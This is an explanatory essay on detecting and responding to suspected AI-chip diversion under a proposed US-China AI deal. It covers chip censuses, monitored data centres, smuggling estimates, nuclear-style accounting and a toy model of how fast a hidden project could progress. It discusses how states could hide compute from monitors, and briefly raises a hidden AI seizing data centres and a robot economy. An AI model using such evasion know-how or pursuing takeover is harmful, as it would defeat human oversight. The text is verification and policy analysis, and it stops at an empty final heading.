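# Responding to Suspected Chip Diversion Under an AI Arms-Control Deal

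## What would the deal limit, and how does suspicion of diversion arise?

An AI arms-control deal is an agreement between rival states to limit AI development and let each check on the other. Proposals usually centre on the United States and China and focus on the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. A party that wants to cheat therefore has to hide chips. Diversion means moving AI chips out of the stock that the deal counts and inspects, or keeping them out of it from the start. A covert project is a secret AI programme that a state runs on diverted chips in breach of the deal. Trouble can start well before anyone uncovers such a project, when one government suspects diversion but cannot prove it.

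As of December 2026, the United States and China have no such deal to limit AI development or let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Their best-known joint statement on AI is far narrower. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not provide for inspections.

The most detailed published design is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, released in July 2026. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo from the same month, puts the group's odds of Plan A or something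 like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Dave Friedman's critique, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports a range of 3 to 15 per cent across individual authors; the figures may differ because of how closely a real deal would have to match the text. Friedman also cites the group's own estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

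Plan A has some value despite its low odds of adoption. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks that the plan "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it is worthwhile, because verification and strong transparency would help a lot even if governments did the rest badly. Plan A is also unusual in working through what happens when China cheats.

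### Why the deal counts chips

Advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. A United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI (2025) lists this first among the technical arguments for aiming checks at hardware, noting that developers cannot do without compute and will likely rely on it more as systems become more capable. Governments can use this dependence by controlling where the hardware goes, or by changing its design so that the chips help with monitoring.

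Only a few companies design AI chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few can manufacture them, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, points out in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog Astral Codex Ten that all of these firms are in the United States, China or states that depend heavily on one of the two.

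After leaving the factory, most chips end up in a small number of places. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that something like 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress would be in large data centres owned by big companies. Alexander describes these as the size of small cities, using as much electricity as entire power plants produce. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the power, computing capacity and cost of the largest ones from satellite images and permits, so outsiders can learn a good deal about these sites without entering them.

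The count would exclude ordinary electronics. An H100, one of Nvidia's high-end AI chips, costs $40,000 according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, so a phone or laptop that costs less cannot contain one. If someone wired together hundreds of small chips instead, delays and memory limits would make each chip far less useful than its raw speed suggests. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model. AI chips differ in power, so a census needs a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the computing power of one H100.

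Chips have another advantage over algorithms, the other main ingredient of AI progress. A rival can steal an algorithm or read it in a paper, but compute does not spread that way. Plan A would therefore let the inspected stock of compute grow while holding algorithmic progress back, so that a hidden project gains as little as possible from advances in the open ones.

This reliance on hardware will not work indefinitely. Alexander concedes that chips and algorithms improve every year, and that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, anyone could hide enough of it to defeat a deal between states that do not trust each other. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thinks researchers will probably find a fundamentally more efficient learning algorithm, and objects that Plan A does nothing to stop them looking. Another commenter replies that this is overstated, because the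 plan includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic research. Both accept that counting chips works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them.

### How Plan A's deal works

Plan A forbids an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors. Ordinary AI development continues under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. In the scenario, the ceiling stays in the mid-2030s at top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers use this pause to learn how to make stronger systems safe. Each country regulates its own companies while the others verify what those companies do.

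The checks begin with new chips. Both governments would tell designers and manufacturers to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors into the factories to see where the output goes. Alexander calls this part easy, since something like it is already in place. But Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025 in breach of American export controls, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Joint control should work better than export controls because Beijing would help enforce it, though that would do little to reassure an American official who suspects Beijing itself.

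The two sides then have to agree where all the existing chips are. Large data centres are easy to find, and the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC should help locate most of the other chips. According to Alexander, the authors think they could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The rest would probably include a disproportionate number that someone had already tried to hide, because a sales record names the first buyer, and a buyer who resold to a smuggler has good reason to conceal it.

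Once both sides agree on the count, they move the chips to declared data centres, which each side registers under the deal and opens to the other's inspectors. Plan A calls these sites "whitesites". Newly made chips go there as well. Inspectors check that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. The equipment then shows each side what the other's chips are doing. It is not ready yet, and Alexander expects it to take one to two years. 80,000 Hours puts the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions and estimates that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

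Companies would also have to publish what they do in their research data centres, down to model architectures and training methods, although their customers' use of AI would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to periodic audits because a company audited once a month could do as it likes between visits. A few officials might also mistake a dangerous experiment for harmless safety research, a mistake that a rival company reading the logs would not make. As a last resort, the plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each side disable or destroy the other's new data centres if the deal breaks down.

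Nearly all of this monitoring covers declared sites, but a diverted chip is somewhere else. To look for it, a state needs its own intelligence services or the right to conduct challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of undeclared sites.

Armed forces and intelligence services also have uses for AI chips, and neither Washington nor Beijing would want to show a rival how its targeting or code-breaking systems work. A deal can allow for this with exempt military compute, meaning AI chips that a party's armed forces or intelligence services may run without the deal's normal inspection. The exemption makes chips even harder to count, because a chip missing from the declared data centres may be lawfully held in a military bunker. A covert project could use the same bunker as cover. The more chips a government may exempt, the more missing chips it can explain away.

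### The MIRI alternative

The main alternative to Plan A would halt progress towards superintelligence rather than pace it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of human extinction from superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the total number of calculations in each AI training run and verify the cap by tracking AI chips. It would also ban research that could make dangerous AI possible within the cap, with auditors inside high-risk organisations as one check, but would still allow today's safe applications. MIRI's researchers expect some chips and research to escape these controls, but argue that the leakage would be too small to sustain a serious superintelligence effort. They would punish proven cheating with measures ranging from sanctions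 to the destruction of AI infrastructure. They concede that the agreement would have drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead and the risk that inspections expose sensitive information. Kokotajlo worries that under a halt, a hidden project gradually overtakes the declared ones while they stand still. A critic in the AI Futures Project discussion thread, who would go further and dismantle the chip industry, replies that a hidden AI could do more harm under Plan A because there would be vast data centres and a robot economy for it to take over.

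### The Chinese covert project

Kokotajlo says the fear of a hidden state project was one of the main concerns behind Plan A from the start, and the scenario has a separate branch about one. In that branch, which he outlined for 80,000 Hours, the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret data centre underneath a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips. The team worked out how much power the site would need, how the chips would get there and how fast its AI would improve, and the authors gave further figures in replies to readers' comments.

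In the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100e. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so that many H100s would draw around 350 megawatts before cooling. This helps explain why the project is at a dam, where it can use the electricity on site without a conspicuous new power line. The world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and roughly half of that is doing AI research, so the open research effort has some 200 times the hidden project's compute. The size of the hidden stock is plausible, since it is smaller than Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had already brought into China by the end of 2025.

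The timing of diversion matters as much as the quantity. The accompanying estimate of what China could divert assumes a competent Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal, when foreign inspectors have no right of access. Chips are easiest to hide before anyone has counted them. A government that means to cheat can tell from the negotiations roughly how long it has to hide them.

The estimate covers how much China could take without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation, and it assumes that the United States would carry out its own side of the plan competently. So at this stage American officials have no proof. They may still have circumstantial evidence, meaning signs that fit diversion but also fit an innocent explanation, such as a shipment that never reached the buyer named on its paperwork or a power station that sends out less electricity than its turbines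 should produce.

The census cannot settle whether a covert project exists. Even if it counted 99 per cent of the world's 200 million chips, two million would be unaccounted for, four times the covert project's entire stock. A gap that size could also appear without any covert project, because chips burn out, are scrapped and change hands without records. An honest China would struggle to close the gap, since it cannot produce chips that no longer exist. Beijing would face the same difficulty in verifying American chips, and would have no better reason to take Washington's word.

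Suspicion of this kind could last for years. By 2040 in the scenario, the authors are very confident that no covert project exists, because of lie detectors and monitoring that can check AI systems without exposing private data. They think a project of this size would very likely come to light even without such technology, though they are less sure of that. Neither judgement helps an American president who has to decide in 2030.

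In the meantime, Kokotajlo proposes that governments set the pace of declared AI projects so that they stay ahead of whatever a covert project might have reached. He adds that governments should not let the declared projects advance too fast, because the covert project is probably stealing much of its progress from them. This approach makes being wrong about China less dangerous and doesn't require proof, but it doesn't help find the missing chips.

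A government that wants to stay in the deal has other options. It can put more into intelligence and press for challenge inspections, at the dam or at any other suspicious site. It can fund a buyback, paying holders to hand over chips for destruction or for addition to the inspected stock. That might draw out brokers and companies who hold chips for profit, but not a state that buried half a million of them under a power station, since resale value was not its motive. It can also propose that both sides cut their exempt military compute, so that fewer missing chips can be lawfully explained, though its own military would then have to open some data centres to inspection too.

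## How strong is the evidence when nothing is proved?

The choice among these options depends partly on how likely it is that China is cheating, and American officials would have to judge that from circumstantial evidence. They might find chips missing from sales records, unexplained electricity use or payments through obscure companies. AI researchers might disappear from public view, or a defector might allege cheating. A useful sign would appear often if China were cheating and rarely if it weren't, but most of these would appear fairly often in both cases.

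### The signs and their innocent explanations

Sales records will almost certainly have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to owners in China, and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Many of those presumably belong to small customers whom nobody has tried to identify.

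Records can also be wrong. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its ownership data because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a residual category called "Other". This bookkeeping error had added about 1 million H100e, or 5 per cent, to the world total, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled into China through 2025.

Customs figures have similar problems. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. It describes the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' figures for the same trade rarely match, because customs agencies classify goods differently and may disagree about where a shipment started or ended, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

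Unexplained power use is weaker evidence than it sounds. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts day and night. Most commercial buildings do not have such a flat load, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories and paper mills do. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, some drawing up to 500 megawatts, which is more than the hidden data centre at the dam would need. If a hydroelectric station sends out less power than its turbines should produce, the reservoir may be low, a turbine may be out of service, or a nearby smelter may be using the power.

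Satellite images can help tell these apart, because large data centres need distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably pick out ordinary data centres above about 10 megawatts, though they warn that this threshold rests on a single open-source analysis. They do not rule out that an owner trying to hide a site could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, but they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The project in Plan A is five times that size.

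Money trails lead to brokers and shell companies, but ownership in the legal chip trade is often complicated too. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to other firms in Southeast Asia. American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power abroad, so a payment from Shanghai to a Malaysian data centre may just be for legal cloud services. Evidence of intent is much stronger because it is hard to explain innocently. Fortune (2026) quotes messages from court records in which an alleged smuggler tells a partner to delete all mention of China, then adds that "no one can hold it as evidence against us".

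A covert project would also need skilled people, who would stop publishing and leave their public jobs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. Today a researcher who stops publishing may have joined a secretive start-up or taken a military job that the deal allows. A deal that banned some lines of research would also push people to change jobs. Only two of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring where researchers work.

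A defector can tell officials what a building is for, which they cannot learn from a power meter. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well and point to strong precedent for them. But a defector may be passing on rumours, or may be lying for money or asylum, like the informant whose invented mobile weapons laboratories helped make the case for invading Iraq in 2003. Officials should weigh such a report by how many of its details they can check, such as a date, a supplier or the name of a previously unmentioned site.

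### How much could China hide?

Plan A estimates that, with a competent effort and a year's head start, China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute while leaving only circumstantial evidence. This is an 80 per cent interval, so there is an estimated one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. With 200 million H100e in the world, the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

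Readers of the plan have also cited a median of about 1.5 million H100e, which is 0.75 per cent of the world total and in the middle of the range. The 500,000 chips under the dam in the scenario are only 0.25 per cent of the world total, so the covert project is a fairly modest success for Beijing.

The claim that the two governments could track 98.5 per cent of existing chips is harder to fit in. If that means the world's chips, the missing 1.5 per cent comes to 3 million H100e, just above the top of the range, so 98.5 per cent would be a cautious estimate of how much the census would find. But Astral Codex Ten makes a much stronger claim, that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's own chips under inspection. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had around 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If it still had that share in 2029,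 it would own about 18 million H100e, and 1.5 per cent of that is only 270,000.

| What is missing | H100e | Share of the world's 200 million | Share of a Chinese stock of 18 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 per cent of China's chips | 270,000 | 0.14% | 1.5% |
| The covert project at the dam | 500,000 | 0.25% | 2.8% |
| Median estimate of diversion | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 8.3% |
| Top of the 80 per cent interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 15.6% |
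| 1.5 per cent of the world's chips | 3 million | 1.5% | 16.7% |

On the median estimate, American inspectors would be tracking less than 92 per cent of China's chips. The 1.5 million H100e would be only 1.5 per cent of China's stock if China had 100 million H100e, half of the world total. The worldwide reading fits the plan's other numbers much better, and an official who relied on the Chinese reading would be too confident.

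Weaker evidence could accumulate well before the United States had proof, and a diversion near the top of the range would probably leave a good deal of it. The median also doesn't account for the chance that American intelligence finds the chips later. The research team says it remains substantially uncertain about covert projects, and its members had different intuitions.

### What the smuggling record adds

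Estimates of chip smuggling provide a rough check on these numbers. Epoch AI's median estimate for the period through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. To reach it, Epoch AI added up chips that had reportedly left legal supply chains and separately estimated how many were on sale inside China.

The first route starts from twelve cases, mostly of alleged diversion, that together involve about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up roughly nine-tenths of the total, and one of them concerns the American server maker Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that a contractor pleaded guilty to four counts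 in October. The co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Even in this case the quantity is uncertain, because the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China.

The other large case began as a counting problem like the one a treaty census would face. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI treated the missing 50,000 as weaker evidence than an indictment, and in its model it allowed for the possibility that none of them had gone to China. In December 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to Scripps News' *Chinese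 CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The accusation is untested and does not explain where the 50,000 processors went, but it makes an innocent explanation less likely.

To get from known cases to a total, Epoch AI has to guess what share of smuggling is detected. Its median guess is about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60. This method gives a median of about 530,000 H100e. The second method multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the volume each one handles, and gives about 700,000. The two estimates are reassuringly close, but each relies on a guess about sales or shipments that nobody has seen.

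An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered 2024 alone. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China that year, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Part of its evidence was 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The quantities on offer implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers can advertise chips they do not have, and several sellers can advertise the same chips.

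Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, more than double the top of Plan A's range. The two figures measure different things, so the gap is not necessarily bad news for the plan. Smugglers were hiding chips from Washington, whereas a covert project would have to hide them from a census that Beijing was supposed to help with. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and many buyers have little to hide from their own government. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to trace some of these chips and found that the likely buyers included universities and research institutes. If Beijing ordered such buyers to declare their chips, most would have no obvious reason to refuse.

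Plan A's range depends on competent American enforcement, yet smugglers appear to have moved chips equivalent to hundreds of thousands of H100s past American controls. This record also makes missing chips weaker evidence of a covert project. Chips were disappearing into China for ordinary commercial reasons long before any deal, so smuggling would be the first explanation to consider if a shipment vanished in 2029.

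### How nuclear inspectors treat a shortfall

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with missing stock for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses a quantity called material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

At a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid, the measured amount almost never matches the records exactly, because some material sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste, and every instrument has some error. Inspectors therefore compare the shortfall with the error they would expect from honest measurement. An unusually large shortfall leads to questions, new measurements and perhaps an investigation, but it does not count as proof of theft.

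Inspectors also need to know how large a loss would matter. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

At a big plant, measurement error can be much larger than these amounts. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1 per cent, that error is 80 kilograms. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a loss has to be about 3.3 times the standard error for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it with a 5 per cent false alarm rate. That is 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, so the IAEA cannot rely on an annual balance alone and also uses cameras, seals and more frequent checks. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its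 Tokai reprocessing plant had come up 206 kilograms of plutonium short over about 25 years. Officials attributed most of the gap to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much plutonium had gone in.

By the same arithmetic, a chip census could miss a large diversion. If a count of 200 million H100e has a standard error of 1 per cent, or 2 million, the smallest diversion that inspectors could reliably catch from the total alone is 6.6 million. To reliably catch a diversion of 500,000, they would need a standard error of about 150,000, which is less than 0.08 per cent.

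Chips are easier to count than plutonium solution because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, more like the fuel assemblies at a power reactor. Where inspectors count whole items, the IAEA expects no shortfall, and a single missing item needs explaining. A count inside a declared data centre could be that exact. Most of the error in a chip census would come from chips that never reached such a site, so a gap left over from before the deal means fairly little. If 5,000 chips disappeared from a data centre where inspectors had already recorded every serial number, that would be far more alarming than a much larger gap from before the deal.

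There is no agreed significant quantity for chips. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, MIRI's draft agreement would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s. Two others set their limits in operations per second. At about 10^15 operations per second for each H100, one would require a licence from roughly 100 H100s and ban clusters above roughly 10,000, while the other would require a licence from roughly 1,000 and ban clusters above roughly 100,000. Unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, any such number would have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

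### Putting a probability on the suspicion

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It combines a starting probability, called the prior, with an estimate of how much more likely the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose American officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that China has a covert project. They then learn that a large shipment never reached its buyer, and judge that this is five times as likely if China is cheating as if it is honest. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by five gives odds of 5 to 9, or 5 chances in 14, which is about 36 per cent. The officials should now be much more worried, but China probably still has no covert project.

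Suppose two agencies report the missing shipment, and neither mentions that both heard about it from the same customs broker. Officials who treat the reports as independent multiply the odds by five twice. The odds become 25 to 9, a probability of 74 per cent, and the government now thinks China is probably cheating, even though the second report added no new information.

| Prior | After one sign five times likelier under cheating | After counting that sign twice by mistake |
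|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 34% |
| 10% | 36% | 74% |
| 30% | 68% | 91% |

The middle column also shows how two honest officials can look at the same evidence and disagree. One who began by putting the chance of cheating at 2 per cent still thinks it is unlikely, while one who began at 30 per cent thinks it is probable. Arguing about the shipment will not settle this, because they disagree about China's general willingness to cheat.

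The smuggling evidence is easy to double count. China Economic Review credits Reuters for its report of the Super Micro guilty plea, and AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) has almost the same wording, so the two count as one report. Different reports can also count the same chips. The Financial Times reported that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in about three months of 2025, and Epoch AI warns that some of these may be the same chips that appear in the Super Micro indictment.

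Published estimates can share sources in the same way. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put total smuggling at 452,000 H100e, which is similar to the CNAS and Epoch AI estimates. But ChinaTalk's estimate started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's calculation of resale inside China also relies heavily on CNAS. Together, the three estimates are weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be, but stronger than one, because Epoch AI added its own database of cases.

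The result also depends on the multiplier of five, which reflects an honest China's record-keeping as much as a dishonest China's behaviour. If almost any census would leave a 1 per cent gap, officials are about as likely to find one whether or not China is honest. The multiplier is then close to one, and the officials should keep their estimate at about 10 per cent.

The weight a sign deserves also depends on how analysts found it. If one honest power station in ten has some odd shortfall in its output, analysts who check 50 stations should expect to find about five suspicious ones even if there is no covert project anywhere. A briefing that mentions only the worst of the five would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The same shortfall would deserve far more weight if a defector had named that station before anyone checked its output.

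A search that finds nothing is also evidence. Suppose the officials who put the chance of a covert project at 36 per cent order a search that would find a real one six times in ten and would never mistake an innocent site for one. If the search finds nothing, their estimate should fall to about 18 per cent. Repeating the same search would lower it by less, because the searchers would probably miss the same things again.

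## How much could a hidden stock of chips achieve?

A government that has searched and found nothing might still put the chance of a covert project at 18 per cent, as in the example above. How worried it should be depends on what the project could do with its chips. An 18 per cent chance would be an emergency if 500,000 hidden H100e could produce superintelligence in two years, but if it would take until the 2040s, the government would have time to keep looking.

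Plan A projects something close to the slow case. A reader in the AI Futures Project discussion thread took the covert branch to imply that the project under the dam reaches TED-AI in about 2043 and superintelligence about a year later. The Plan A team replied by explaining why progress would be so slow and did not dispute the dates.

### Why the authors expect slow progress

The paper's argument starts from compute. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, so a lab with few chips learns slowly even if its staff are talented. Besides the 200-fold gap between the covert project and the world's open research effort, the paper estimates that the project would have roughly 30 times less compute than a leading lab had just before the deal, even if China ran the diversion very competently. The two ratios are compatible if a single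 leading lab had about 15 million H100e. The 30-fold gap is probably the better guide to the project's speed, because rival labs did not pool their chips or share all their results.

The covert project would also struggle to get help from legally operated AI. By the mid-2030s, TED-AI systems are in wide use and could be excellent AI researchers. But they run in declared data centres, where the AI Futures Project expects monitoring to expose anyone who uses them for secret AI research. In its scenario, the international body that runs the deal also decides that publicly released systems should be bad at AI research. The covert researchers would have to rely on their own skills and whatever weaker AI they could run themselves.

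Slow progress also gives the other side longer to find the site. Overall, the authors' best guess is that such a project has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching TED-AI undetected before 2040. They think the deal is much more likely to fail than the project is to succeed, as the 48 per cent estimate that Friedman cites implies.

The 10 per cent estimate appears to be conditional on the covert project existing, so an official who puts the chance of that at 36 per cent should put the chance of a secret Chinese TED-AI by this route at about 3.6 per cent. The estimate also combines the chance that the project is too slow with the chance that someone finds it. If American intelligence has a 70 per cent chance of finding the project before 2040, a 10 per cent chance of undetected success means that a project that stays hidden has a one-in-three chance of succeeding. A government with poor sources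 inside China should pay more attention to the one-in-three figure.

### Which assumptions matter most

Four inputs do most of the work in an estimate like this: the size of the hidden stock, the amount of algorithmic progress that reaches it, the capability of its AI at the start, and the date of the deal. A toy model, much cruder than the authors' own, shows how they interact. Suppose a leading lab at full strength would have needed *W* years to get from the project's starting point to TED-AI. The lab had *R* times as much compute as the project, and open research gives the project a share *L* of the remaining progress for free. Then:

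covert project's time = *W* × (1 − *L*) × *R*^α

The exponent α measures how much the speed of research depends on compute. If α is 1, a lab with half the chips works at half the speed, and if α is 0, the number of chips makes no difference. With one year of lab work left, a 30-fold gap in compute, no leakage and an α of 0.7, the project needs about 11 years. An α of 0.7 roughly reproduces the paper's estimate of a decade, so it is a reasonable baseline for varying the other numbers, but there is no independent evidence for it here.

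| Change to the starting assumptions | Years to TED-AI |
|---|---|
| None (500,000 H100e, one year of lab work left, no leakage) | 11 |
| Hidden stock of 200,000 H100e | 21 |
| Hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e | 5 |
| Hidden stock of 2.8 million H100e | 3 |
| Open research supplies half the remaining progress | 5 |
| Deal comes a year earlier | 22 |
| Deal comes six months later | 5 |
| Compute matters less (α = 0.5) | 5 |
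| Compute matters more (α = 1) | 30 |
| A leaked algorithm makes each hidden chip ten times as productive | 2 |

Halving the remaining work, through leaked research or a later deal, halves the time a hidden project needs, while doubling its stock of chips cuts that time by only about 38 per cent. The size of the stock still matters a great deal because governments are so unsure of it. Across Plan A's 80 per cent interval for diversion, the time needed ranges from 21 years with the least diversion to 3 years with the most.

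Moderately pessimistic assumptions also shorten the timetable when combined. If the project has 1.5 million H100e and open research supplies half the progress, it needs only two and a half years. Since 1.5 million is the median estimate of what China could divert, officials should not treat the dam project's timetable as typical.

The toy model leaves out chip wear, which would help the inspecting side. One participant in the AI Futures Project thread believes that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use, and adds that a covert project might be unable to replace them. If half the stock failed every five years, the project in the first row of the table would keep slowing down and stall about 95 per cent of the way to TED-AI. If only 5 per cent failed each year, the project would get there in 14 years instead of 11. The five-year figure is the participant's impression rather than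 a measured failure rate, and a careful operator could run the chips gently or hide spares.

### How much research would leak?

The reader who worked out the 2043 date was baffled that a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year of work. In the scenario, the deal takes full effect about a year before unrestricted racing would have produced superintelligence. Plan A then makes companies publish nearly everything they learn about algorithms, which the covert project could use.

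The authors reply that the compute gap explains most of the delay. But they accept that leakage is a real question, and limiting leakage is one of their main reasons for wanting declared projects to rely on more chips rather than better algorithms.

Some algorithmic progress is hard to copy even after publication. A paper can describe a new architecture or a better optimiser, but it can't contain a huge library of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Other techniques only help in very large training runs. One commenter in the thread estimates, without giving a source, that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, published research would help a small project much less than the reader feared. However, task libraries are computer files, and a state that can smuggle half a million chips can probably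 steal them.

Plan A therefore needs regulators to slow algorithmic research itself. Its authors had hoped that compulsory publication would do some of the slowing, because companies would spend less on discoveries they had to give away. But many researchers like to publish, and would find a company that does so a more attractive place to work. According to a commenter who interviewed one of the authors on a podcast, the author found this objection compelling and conceded that regulation has to do most of the slowing.

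Another critic doubts that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two. In the critic's scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use, and academics notice that the model also seems smarter. By the time a 200-person American agency has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it.

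In the scenario's own example, a Chinese company reports in 2031 promising early results in continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills on the job from small amounts of data. The AI Futures Project says this would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. The American president and Xi Jinping argue, threaten each other and finally agree to a ban. By then, the early results have been public long enough for companies around the world to debate them. The ban would stop declared labs from pursuing the idea, leaving only the covert project working on it.

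Secrecy would reduce some of this leakage. A commenter proposes limiting advanced research to people with security clearances and keeping American and Chinese officials in each other's labs at all times. One author is open to stricter controls if the political will exists, but worries that they would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. This kind of secrecy would keep new methods from criminals and small states, but it would do little about the case that matters most here, because Chinese officials would be present when American researchers discovered those methods.

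### A far more efficient algorithm

All these estimates assume that powerful AI will keep needing a lot of compute, but the human brain is evidence that it might not. One common estimate is that matching the brain's processing would take about 10^15 operations per second, roughly what one H100 can do, though this could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. If the estimate is right, the chips under the dam already have the raw processing power of 500,000 brains, and the project lacks only the right algorithm.

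The authors answer that large advances of this kind, which need far less compute than frontier systems use, have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. The authors would worry more if someone showed why Plan A would increase the effort going into the search for such designs.

If the TED-AI systems in wide use from the mid-2030s could do AI research, far more labour would go into the search for better algorithms than ever before, which is a fairly good reason to expect faster progress. The plan relies on making the released systems bad at this work and on monitoring how people use them. Those measures might succeed, but the historical record offers no evidence on whether they will.

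Discovering the algorithm would cause trouble even if it were kept from the public. Under the proposal for cleared researchers, Washington and Beijing would both know the algorithm, and each could secretly run it on a small hidden stock of chips. The commenter who suggested the clearances agreed, when another participant raised this problem, that the discovery would still be very bad news, and defended secrecy mainly as a way to delay it.

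Another commenter thinks the deal's main trigger for a response should be a change in how much compute frontier AI needs. The two governments could measure each year how many chips a competent team needs to reproduce a fixed level of capability. If that number fell from 15 million H100e to one million, a hidden stock of 500,000 would become much more dangerous even if no one diverted another chip.

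### What 2026 adds

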